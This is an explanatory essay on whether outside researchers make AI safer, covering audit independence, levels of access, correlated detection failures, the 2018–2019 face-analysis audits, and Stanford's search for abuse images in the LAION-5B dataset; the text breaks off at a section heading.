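# Does participation by academic and civil society researchers make AI safer?

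## The claim and how to test it

Many people in the field believe that AI becomes safer under broad participation, meaning that many outside researchers of different kinds can study the systems, not only a few organisations that the developer picked. An outside researcher studies an AI system without working for its developer or answering to it, for example at a university, a charity, a campaign group or an independent evaluator. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous behaviour, and everyone else mostly learns what they decide to publish.

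It is plausible that participation by academic and civil society researchers makes AI safer. This is a causal claim that when outsiders examine a system, fewer people come to harm than otherwise would have. Many things can prevent an examination from reducing harm.

### Who counts as an outsider

An audit is a systematic check of a system or organisation against a stated standard or claim. Other industries classify audits by who conducts them, as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outsider Oversight*. A company conducts first-party audits of its own products, a contractual partner or someone that partner hires conducts second-party audits, and an ostensibly independent body conducts third-party audits. Raji, Xu and colleagues note that investigations by academics, journalists and non-profits usually don't count as audits under this convention, even though these groups have exposed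 serious failures.

For AI models, it is more useful to classify testing by the tester's contractual relationship to the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, uses this approach. The developer does first-party testing, its contractors do second-party testing, and people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer do third-party testing.

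Developers use the last term more broadly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "third party" assessors who sign non-disclosure agreements, are offered payment (some decline it), and need the company's approval before they publish. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) would class them all as internal auditors, because it defines an external auditor as one with no contractual relationship to the target. That seems a bit harsh on groups that bring their own methods and whose pay, according to OpenAI, never depends on the result. But it would be just as odd to treat them like a university team that answers to nobody at the company.

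Independence is better understood as a matter of degree, and it depends on who controls the evaluator's pay, questions, methods and publication. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a four-grade scale for part of this. The lowest grade is a company reviewing itself. The second is a review by another of its teams under the same managers, the third is an audit by an outside firm that the company pays, and the highest is an audit by someone whom another party appoints and pays and who can enforce a right of access. They place most third-party audits of algorithms today in the third grade.

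### What outsiders can see

The weakest kind of access is public use, where a researcher uses the same chatbot as everyone else. This requires nothing extra from the developer. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safety filters around the product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits can leave the researcher with too few answers for sound statistics.

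A programming interface, or API, lets the researcher's own software send prompts in bulk. The developer can extend this access, for instance by offering a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access as long as the researcher sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They object to relying on it because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator thought of.

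Fine-tuning means training the model further on data the researcher chooses. A model may refuse a dangerous request even though it is capable of fulfilling it. A little fine-tuning can remove the refusal and show what the model can do, which gives a better estimate of the worst a determined misuser could get from it.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Someone who has them can run the model, alter it and watch its internal activity as it produces an answer. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such white-box methods uncovered capabilities that testing with prompts had missed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model has to grant access, but it can let researchers run these analyses through a controlled interface or on its own premises without releasing the weights.

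Access can also include internal records and staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should see governance records and training processes and interview employees, because risk comes from how a company behaves as well as from what its model does. Prompting the model, for example, can't show whether a safety team was pressured to sign off early. Embedded assessors, who work inside the developer, get the most access of this kind. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late for some problems.

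Time constrains all of these. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

Auditors with more access to a company tend to be less independent of it. Birhane and colleagues observe that auditors with no formal connection to a company typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation. Auditors who do get it have usually signed an agreement with the company.

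### Why outsiders might make AI safer

Supporters of broad participation expect three benefits from it: independent scrutiny, a diversity of methods, and public accountability.

The argument for independent scrutiny starts from the weaknesses of self-assessment, and Brundage and colleagues name two. Close-knit teams are prone to groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. And a company that wants to release a product has a commercial reason to find it safe enough. Outsiders can also be wrong, but usually not for these reasons.

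Bommasani and colleagues add that thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than any developer employs or contracts. These people also come from places, institutions and disciplines that are poorly represented among developers' staff, so they may notice what the staff overlook. On accountability, Bommasani and colleagues argue that once safety measures are public and verified, a company that cuts corners will stand out, and its competitors will have a reason to do better.

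Much of their support for this claim is historical analogy. Energy companies, for example, did not fully share their insights into climate change, and outside assessment "could have provided" governments with better evidence for policy. That is a reasonable guess about what would have happened, but the same kind of guess is the hardest part of the claim to establish for AI.

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, makes a broader case. Konwinski worries mainly about a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier, and sees reduced safety as one consequence. The central claim is that "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." Konwinski argues that medicine, aviation and engineering advanced because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so if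 AI carries catastrophic risks, more of the best researchers should be working on it. Konwinski proposes a research commons with computing power on the scale of the frontier companies, where scientists could do that work without joining one of them.

Aviation is a good comparison, but it specifically supports having official channels that carry fault reports to people who can act on them, rather than participation in general. One such channel, described by Bommasani and colleagues, is a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Raji and colleagues likewise found that every established audit system they surveyed, from nursing homes to financial statements, gave auditors some way to reach confidential information. People who find an error in a closed commercial model depend on the developer to fix it, whereas those in a commons that trains its own models can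 fix it themselves.

### Five steps from access to effect

For outside research to reduce harm, five steps have to succeed in order.

1. Access: researchers can examine the system deeply enough to find the flaw. This fails if the developer restricts what they see. In December 2026, for instance, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* that narrowed access might leave the evaluator without a definitive finding.
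2. Discovery: they find a real flaw that the developer did not know about or had not taken seriously. This fails if the test produces a false negative, meaning that a dangerous capability exists and the evaluators do not detect it.
3. Disclosure: the finding reaches somebody who can act on it. This fails if a contract lets the developer hold back publication.
4. Correction: the developer, or somebody with power over it, changes the system. This fails if the company ignores the finding, which Raji and colleagues list among the ordinary hazards of auditing.
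5. Effect: the change reduces harm. This fails if the same weakness remains elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues note that prompts which defeat one language model's safeguards have often worked on many others, so a repair at one company may just send the misuser to the next.

The chance of completing all five steps can be low even if each step is likely to succeed. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, only about a third of attempts would complete all five. With a 50 percent chance at each step, about 3 percent would.

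Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer that expects outside review may invest in stronger safeguards beforehand, in which case the research does some good even if the researchers find nothing. This route skips part of the chain, but it still requires access and disclosure, since a company has little reason to prepare for reviewers who can't examine its systems or can't tell anyone what they find.

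The objections to broad participation mostly attack particular steps:

- Outsiders often lack the access they would need to assess risk, as Brundage and colleagues concede while arguing for more outside auditing.
- Some of the relevant experiments need infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the big companies, which is why OpenAI asked assessors to review its worst-case tests of an open-weight model instead of repeating them.
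- Open participation brings noise, because without common technical standards evaluators design their tests differently and nobody can easily compare the results, a problem that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises even about the few specialist organisations.
- Supervising visitors takes up the time of staff who could be doing safety work.
- Wider access creates more chances for secrets to leak, and a dual-use finding helps attackers as well as defenders.
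- The evaluators may not be as independent as they look, a doubt that Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported alongside doubts about the state of the science.
- A company can use a favourable review as cover. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm that advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method while facing legal action over how it had collected its pictures of faces.

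The Forum represents companies that outsiders would examine, so it has an interest in the answer. Its point about standards is still credible, because Bommasani and colleagues, who want more third-party testing, also write that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

### When two teams miss the same flaw

Simple probability explains why supporters put so much weight on diversity in the discovery step. As an invented example, suppose a model has one serious flaw, which the developer's team misses with probability 0.3 and a team of outsiders misses with probability 0.4. If the misses are independent, meaning that one team missing the flaw doesn't change the chance that the other does, both teams miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Adding the outsiders cuts the chance that the flaw goes undetected from 30 percent to 12 percent, even though they are worse at finding it than the developer's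 staff.

Real teams' misses are unlikely to be independent. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two probabilities of a miss and ρ for the correlation between the misses, which is zero when they are unrelated and rises as the teams tend to fail on the same flaws. Then:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two AI models that check the same claims, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same reasoning to auditors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, here 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The second is the extra overlap from failing in the same places. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.11, so the total overlap is about 0.23.

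So the outsiders now contribute much less, though they are just as skilled as before. When the developer's team misses the flaw, independent outsiders would catch it 60 percent of the time, and the correlated outsiders only about 23 percent. The probability that both groups miss the flaw can't exceed the lower of their two miss rates, here 0.3. It reaches that limit at a correlation of about 0.8, where the outsiders catch nothing that the developer missed.

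This is why a second team with the same methods adds little. If both teams run the same published tests and have the same idea of what a dangerous answer looks like, they will probably miss the same flaws. Adding more teams of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose a shared blind spot hides 20 percent of flaws from every team, and each team independently misses a quarter of the rest, for a total of 40 percent. Five such teams together would still miss slightly over 20 percent, while five fully independent teams with the same 40 percent miss rate would together miss about 1 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow this model from reliability engineering, where engineers use it for backup components that fail for the same reason.

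There is decent evidence that independence is hard to achieve. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately developed programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They used 27 versions of a program, all written to one specification. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander's summary, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later theoretical explanation is that some inputs are hard, and all versions tend to fail on them. AI judges show a similar pattern. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

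Their own experiment complicates the case for diversity. They compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. In one version, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another version, the share rose slightly. The fall in correlation was too small to make much difference, and how often each checker erred mattered too. The invented example also shows that outsiders have to be reasonably good as well as different. A team whose misses had nothing to do with the developer's, but who missed the flaw 80 percent of the time, would lower the chance that both miss it to 0.24, no better than the competent team with the correlation of 0.5.

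None of these experiments measured teams of safety researchers, so the 0.5 above is only an illustration. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size for AI companies and their critics could be almost anything.

### What would count as evidence

A safety outcome is a change in harm, or in a measured property of a system that bears on harm. Reports, developers' promises, and scorecard grades are not safety outcomes. To show that outside researchers produced a safety outcome, one would want measurements from before and after their work, a comparison group, and an account of what would have happened without them (the counterfactual).

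Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that researchers find a chatbot giving usable instructions for fraud in 20 of 100 test conversations, and that three months after they publish, the figure is 5. On a before-and-after measure, that is an improvement of 15 points. Suppose also that a rival chatbot with the same weakness, which no outsiders had examined, serves as a comparison group. It went from 20 to 12 over the same months, perhaps because the whole industry was adopting better training methods. If both chatbots would otherwise have improved equally, the researchers' work accounts for 7 of the 15 points. Now suppose that the developer's own engineers had already found the problem and scheduled a full repair for the following month. Then the researchers brought the repair forward by a few weeks, which is worth something, but much less than it seemed from the 15-point improvement.

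Each of these checks can mislead. The rival's staff can read the published report too, and if they quietly fix their own product, the comparison will understate what the research achieved. A developer can train its model on the exact conversations in the test, which improves the score but doesn't stop fraudsters who use slightly different wording. Records of when a company learned of a flaw and when it decided to act would settle many of these questions, but outsiders seldom see them.

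Medicine handles the problem with randomised trials, which assign treatment at random. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the science of AI is too immature for policy to rest on such evidence alone, so they accept a wider range, including case comparisons and simulations. This is reasonable for making decisions under uncertainty, but it means that most evidence about outside research will be weaker than a trial, and confidence in it should be lower.

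Counting publications does not work as a test. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 on auditing AI, some of which examined auditing as a practice rather than a particular system. Looking across academia and other fields, they concluded that only a subset of audit studies led to the accountability outcomes their authors wanted, such as a product recall, a redesign or a new regulation, and called such impact "fairly uncommon". *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) similarly describes tangible accountability from audit studies as "far from a given reality".

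A published report is evidence of access, discovery and disclosure, but not of correction or effect. Ten reports may all describe the same flaw, especially if the teams share their methods. A report can also do damage if a company uses the fact that it was audited to look accountable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) warns of this practice, called audit-washing, alongside a case with real consequences, in which the British data regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data.

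Counting can also miss successes, because a flaw that a developer fixes before release may never appear in a paper. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then addressed.

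## Audits of commercial face analysis, 2018 to 2019

In February 2018 two academics published error rates for three companies' face analysis software. Within months all three companies had released more accurate versions. A follow-up study measured the change and compared the results with those of two companies the original study had left out. The case therefore has before-and-after measurements and a rough comparison group, which is rare in outside research on AI.

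Face analysis software estimates characteristics such as gender or age from a photograph. Facial recognition software compares a face with other faces to identify the person. The audits tested face analysis, but most worries about policing involve facial recognition, and much of the later argument was about how far results for one apply to the other.

### Gender Shades

The idea for the audits came from an art project. As MIT News reported in *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, was building an installation that used a commercial face-tracking program to follow people's head movements. The program worked so unreliably on darker-skinned users that the team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate the installation. Buolamwini then submitted selfies to several commercial programs.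 Some did not detect a face, and the others repeatedly got her gender wrong.

The companies' own engineers could have noticed this, but it would have had little effect on scores on the usual benchmarks (fixed sets of test items). Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the people in IJB-A, a benchmark released by the US government. A program that misjudged a third of them would have lost only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

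In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries elect many women and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The three lightest types counted as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the benchmark.

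In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. All three sold the classifiers through an API, so the researchers needed no more access than any customer had. These are the percentages of faces that each classifier got wrong:

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
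|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Each company's classifier was about 88 percent accurate or better overall, but darker-skinned women accounted for between 61 and 72 percent of the errors. For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the classifiers were wrong about 47 percent of the time, only slightly better than random guessing.

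Picture quality might have explained the pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, because that country's parliament had good, consistent photographs and members of many skin types. The pattern held, and every mistake Microsoft's classifier made on these portraits was on a darker-skinned woman.

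The researchers sent the companies the paper in December 2017, with the company names removed, and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Security specialists disclose software flaws in roughly the same way. Naming several rivals at once added pressure, because any company that fixed its product would make the others look worse. Public scorecards of AI companies rely on the same effect.

The audit was fairly independent. Gebru was a graduate student at Stanford during the work but had joined Microsoft, one of the audited companies, by the time the paper came out. This was a potential conflict of interest, although the published figures were unfavorable to Microsoft.

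### The retest

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same benchmark again in August 2018. They retested the three original companies and added Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The error rates for darker-skinned women, in percent, were:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
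|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | No | not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | not measured | 31.4 |

Overall accuracy also rose at the three named companies, so they hadn't improved results for darker-skinned women by doing worse on everyone else. Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

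Most studies of an audit's effects can only show that a company changed something afterwards. Here the auditors ran the same test on the same day on companies they had previously named and companies they had not, which gives some idea of what the industry looked like without the audit. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates in the same range as those of the three named companies in 2017. The natural explanation is that the named companies improved because the audit had named them.

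### Did the audit cause the improvement?

That reading has several weaknesses. Nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru picked large vendors with suitable products. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because of its police customers, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first study. Kairos is an odd comparison company because its management already knew about the problem and had a chance to fix it. Its error rate was still 22.5 percent, which suggests that companies respond less to reading about an audit than to appearing in one, though a small company may have needed more time.

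The missing 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos are a more serious gap, because both companies might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. IBM improved the least of the three named companies, by about 18 points. To match that, Amazon would have needed a 2017 error rate of about 49 percent, close to random guessing, and Kairos would have needed one of about 40 percent. Both rates are higher than any of the three companies had for darker-skinned women in 2017, so this explanation is possible but seems unlikely.

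The timing of the retest is a harder problem. Amazon released what it called a significant set of improvements in November 2018, three months after the retest and two months before the results came out. If Raji and Buolamwini had tested in December, the contrast might have been much smaller. It is also unclear whether Amazon made those improvements unprompted, since FedScoop reported that Buolamwini had written to the company in June.

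IBM's account also weakens the causal claim. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of its Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that IBM had been working on its new model for eight to nine months. By that account, work began in mid-2017, about half a year before the researchers sent IBM their paper. Puri said the model "isn't specifically a response to [Buolamwini's] paper", but added that IBM had taken up her questions and tested against her benchmark. If that is right, the audit shaped a repair already under way. IBM also improved the least of the companies named in the audit.

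Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when it announced its update, 189 days after the researchers' notice. Face++ released its update a day later and said little in English about why. So the evidence that the audit mattered is good in Microsoft's case, mixed in IBM's, and based mostly on timing in Face++'s. It seems more likely than not that the audit sped up at least some of these corrections, but it is also quite possible that the industry would have made most of them within another year or two without it.

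### Fixes fitted to the benchmark

The named companies might also have lowered their error rates by training their software on the test pictures. The researchers had not given anyone the benchmark before the retest, but the paper named the six parliaments, and anyone could download the portraits from the parliaments' websites.

IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, against the 17 percent that Raji and Buolamwini found. The figures differ because IBM counted only the answers its software gave with a confidence score above 99 percent, while the auditors counted every answer. Customers will see an error rate close to the auditors' figure unless they discard uncertain answers, as IBM did.

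Testing on new pictures is a better check, and Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) did this in October 2019 for *Saving Face*. They tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which earlier public audits had not covered, on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. They also tested tasks besides classifying gender, and for each task they measured the gap in accuracy between the groups on which the software did best and worst.

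On gender, the gap was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. The improvement therefore carried over to pictures outside the original benchmark, which is evidence that companies had not simply tuned their systems to it. Amazon also moved from the group with large errors to the group with small ones after Raji and Buolamwini named it. This is a second, weaker hint that being named matters, but the November 2018 update could also explain the change.

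Microsoft's gap on age, however, was 29.5 points and Amazon's was 29.1, and both companies' software was again least accurate for darker-skinned women. Clarifai's gap was smaller, at 11.2 points, but its software estimated age poorly for everyone. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that the auditors publicly tested.

These numbers warrant some caution. Nobody had measured the age gap in 2017, so it may have shrunk too. The lighter-skinned women photographed were on average five years younger than the darker-skinned women, which could explain part of the gap in guessing age. The photographs came from a public collection, so a company might already have trained on them. Still, a fix that helped equally across tasks would be unlikely to leave a gap of a quarter of a point on gender and 29 points on age.

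In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, ran a much larger test and found similar disparities. It examined 189 facial recognition algorithms, covering most of the industry. When the algorithms had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. Most of the industry still had a large problem with matching faces, whatever the audits had done for gender classification.

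### How the companies replied

Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reports that Microsoft declined to comment and Megvii did not immediately respond. IBM praised the exchange, which it said had informed a new database of a million faces. IBM took the pictures from Flickr, and Raji and colleagues point out that neither the people in them nor those who uploaded them had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset. The database therefore invaded people's privacy, and this harm fell partly on the groups it was supposed to help.

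Amazon fought back. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, called the study misleading. Wood had three main objections:

- The researchers tested facial analysis and drew conclusions about facial recognition, which uses different technology and different training data.
- They did not say what confidence threshold they had used, while Amazon told police to rely only on matches with at least 99 percent confidence.
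- They tested an outdated version. Amazon's own test of the new one, on more than 12,000 images across six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in accuracy on gender.

Wood added that Amazon could not reproduce the results and that the researchers had not taken up its offers to collaborate.

In Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini argued that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that facial analysis and facial recognition are closely related. She said that software can give a wrong result with a high confidence score, and that errors in old versions still matter because customers often keep running them. She also argued that nobody outside Amazon could judge its test without knowing who was in the pictures. The same article quotes a sheriff's office in Oregon that used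 Rekognition: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". The office later said that it used matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

In April 2019, 26 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police (The Star, *Amazon schooled on AI facial technology by Turing Award winner*, 2019). Their letter also disputed Wood's arguments about the study.

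Amazon was right that error rates for gender classification don't measure how often facial recognition misidentifies people, and some press coverage confused the two. The confidence threshold also matters a great deal, as IBM's two figures show. But recommending a threshold protects no one if customers ignore it, and NIST's results later that year made it hard to argue that facial recognition in general was free of demographic differences in accuracy.

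The audits also reduced later researchers' access to the products. Raji and colleagues report that in September 2019 IBM removed facial recognition from its public API, and that Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after the retest. Both changes kept some developers from using flawed products, but they also made those products harder for outsiders to check. Business customers could still use them. No law required these companies to accept audits, so each could withdraw the access that auditors had relied on.

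### Lower error and less harm

The fall in error rates improves safety only if the errors contribute to harm, and for gender classification that connection is fairly weak. Mislabeling a woman as a man in a photo-sorting program is insulting, and can be worse if the program controls access to something. But the most serious harms that critics of the technology describe come from police misidentifying people, or from surveillance that identifies people correctly.

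Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, described two failures of facial recognition to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The technology had wrongly linked Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, to the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, and Majeed received death threats. In South Wales, 91 percent of the police system's matches over ten months were false, and the force stored pictures of more than 2,400 innocent people. Buolamwini also warned that even a gap in accuracy of a few percentage points affects many people when the software examines millions of faces.

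Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a picture of a shoplifter. The retest had found much lower error rates at Microsoft, Face++ and IBM 17 months earlier. But the software that misidentified Williams came from none of the five audited companies, and it matched faces instead of classifying gender. The officers also treated a doubtful match as good enough for an arrest. Better gender classification at Microsoft could not have helped Williams. By early 2025, journalists had found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after a face match.

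Greater accuracy can increase the number of mistakes. If the error rate halves and police then run three times as many searches, they will get 50% more wrong matches. There is no good count of searches to show whether this happened. But Buolamwini had warned Amazon in her letter of June 2018 that flawless software would be just as open to abuse against marginalised communities, a harm that doesn't depend on the error rate.

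Limits on police use are more directly relevant to these harms. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law governing it. Campaigners, shareholders and members of Congress had cited Gender Shades while pressing for such limits.

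It is uncertain how much credit the researchers deserve. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, by the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded, describes the companies' commitments as coming after the police murder of George Floyd and amid growing opposition to biometric surveillance. The protests explain the timing far better than a 2018 paper does. The research probably gave the companies' critics a specific, well-documented complaint to raise at that time. This seems a real contribution, perhaps larger than the fall in error rates, but nobody can measure it. It was also limited to the companies that made the commitments, and other vendors, including those whose software led to Williams's arrest, kept selling to police.

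### Accuracy and rules in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can now repeat the original test. Microsoft decided to retire gender classification, and the Algorithmic Justice League has withdrawn the benchmark because European privacy law protects many of the portraits.

Some facial recognition software that police use still has much higher error rates for some groups than for others. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the algorithm police use to search a national database of custody photographs. At one setting, searches wrongly returned a match 0.04 percent of the time for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. The government said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. Gender Shades had also singled out Black women as the group with the highest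 error rate seven years earlier, in a different product doing a different task.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, except for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack. In the United States, Congress has not enacted the moratorium that Buolamwini asked for in 2019, which leaves the rules largely to states, cities and courts. Williams's lawsuit led to one of the stricter local rules, a 2024 settlement that bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based on a face match alone or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

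## Abuse images in the LAION dataset and from Grok

Buolamwini and Gebru needed only a customer's access and portraits of politicians to test face analysis software. Sexual abuse imagery is harder to study because possessing it is a crime in most countries. Two investigations found ways to study it despite this. In 2023 a researcher at Stanford searched for photographs of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that developers had already used to train image generators. In January 2026 several groups counted the sexualised pictures of real people that the chatbot Grok was posting on the social network X.

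### Searching LAION-5B

Image generators learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures. LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B, one of the largest public collections for this purpose. It consists of about 5.85 billion web links to pictures, each with a caption and a few automatic ratings, such as the probability that the image is explicit. Anyone training a model on it downloads the pictures from the original websites. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator with downloadable weights, trained it on parts of the collection. One of them, Stability AI, had also funded the dataset, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

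LAION had filtered the links before releasing them, but people in the field suspected that some abuse images had slipped through. 404 Media found that LAION's own leaders had discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021. David Thiel was then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harm. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), he said these suspicions had stayed anecdotal, partly because the law forbids people to search for such material. In about September 2023, someone outside Stanford brought the Observatory a sample of suspicious links after failing to get anyone to act on them. None matched a known abuse image, but Thiel went on to search the rest of the dataset.

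In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) relied mainly on digital fingerprints to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Child protection organisations compute a fingerprint, or hash, for each abuse image they identify, so that others can recognise the image without seeing it. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, while a cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel does. Thiel sent links that LAION's software had rated as probably explicit to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.

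The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material, then checked the matches and removed the false ones. Thiel used the confirmed matches to find similar entries elsewhere in the dataset and ran those through PhotoDNA too. Software from Thorn, a child safety organisation, searched for abuse images not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre reviewed its strongest results. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed abuse content themselves.

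The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, about one for every 5.8 million entries. The true number was probably higher, because about 30 percent of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and developers who had downloaded the pictures earlier would have received some that were no longer online. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what the search had found.

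How much these images contributed to what the models could do is less clear. Thiel's report says that a model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children, so it could produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. The report says the images probably still had some influence, and warns that repeated copies of the same picture could lead a model to reproduce the likeness of particular victims. Deleting a few thousand links would therefore remove abuse images from the training data, but might not remove a model's ability to generate new ones.

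### The withdrawal and the cleaned release

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION (2023) said that it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, but that work hadn't led to a withdrawal before. LAION (2024) wrote, when announcing the cleaned version, that the Stanford report had prompted the takedown. This makes it much easier to credit the outsiders here than in the case of IBM, which said its new face analysis model was already under way.

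LAION also complained about learning of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before publication, when Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Buolamwini and Gebru had given the face analysis companies about two months' notice. Thiel's team did report the links to child protection organisations, which could get the pictures taken down at their source. That mattered more to the victims than the state of the dataset. But LAION acted within a day of finding out, so an earlier private warning from Stanford would probably have got the dataset offline sooner.

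If LAION had released a new version of the dataset with only the abuse links removed, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two and obtained a list of links to abuse images. To prevent this, LAION removed the abuse links together with about 65 million others that its filters had marked as explicit and suspicious. It published the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, along with a stricter version that left out about 176 million links.

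LAION searched for the bad links using lists of hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008, and called this figure a "strict upper bound" that refuted talk of many thousands. That claim is too strong, because the lists covered only images already identified, and LAION compared exact hashes, which miss resized copies. The figure could also overstate the number of working links, because many were probably dead. The removal of 65 million links is more reassuring, since nearly all the known abuse images had received extremely high scores for explicitness and the unknown ones probably had too.

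Other outsiders helped repair the dataset. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links that it believed exposed children's private information. LAION could confirm this for only some of the links but removed them all.

### Copies and trained models

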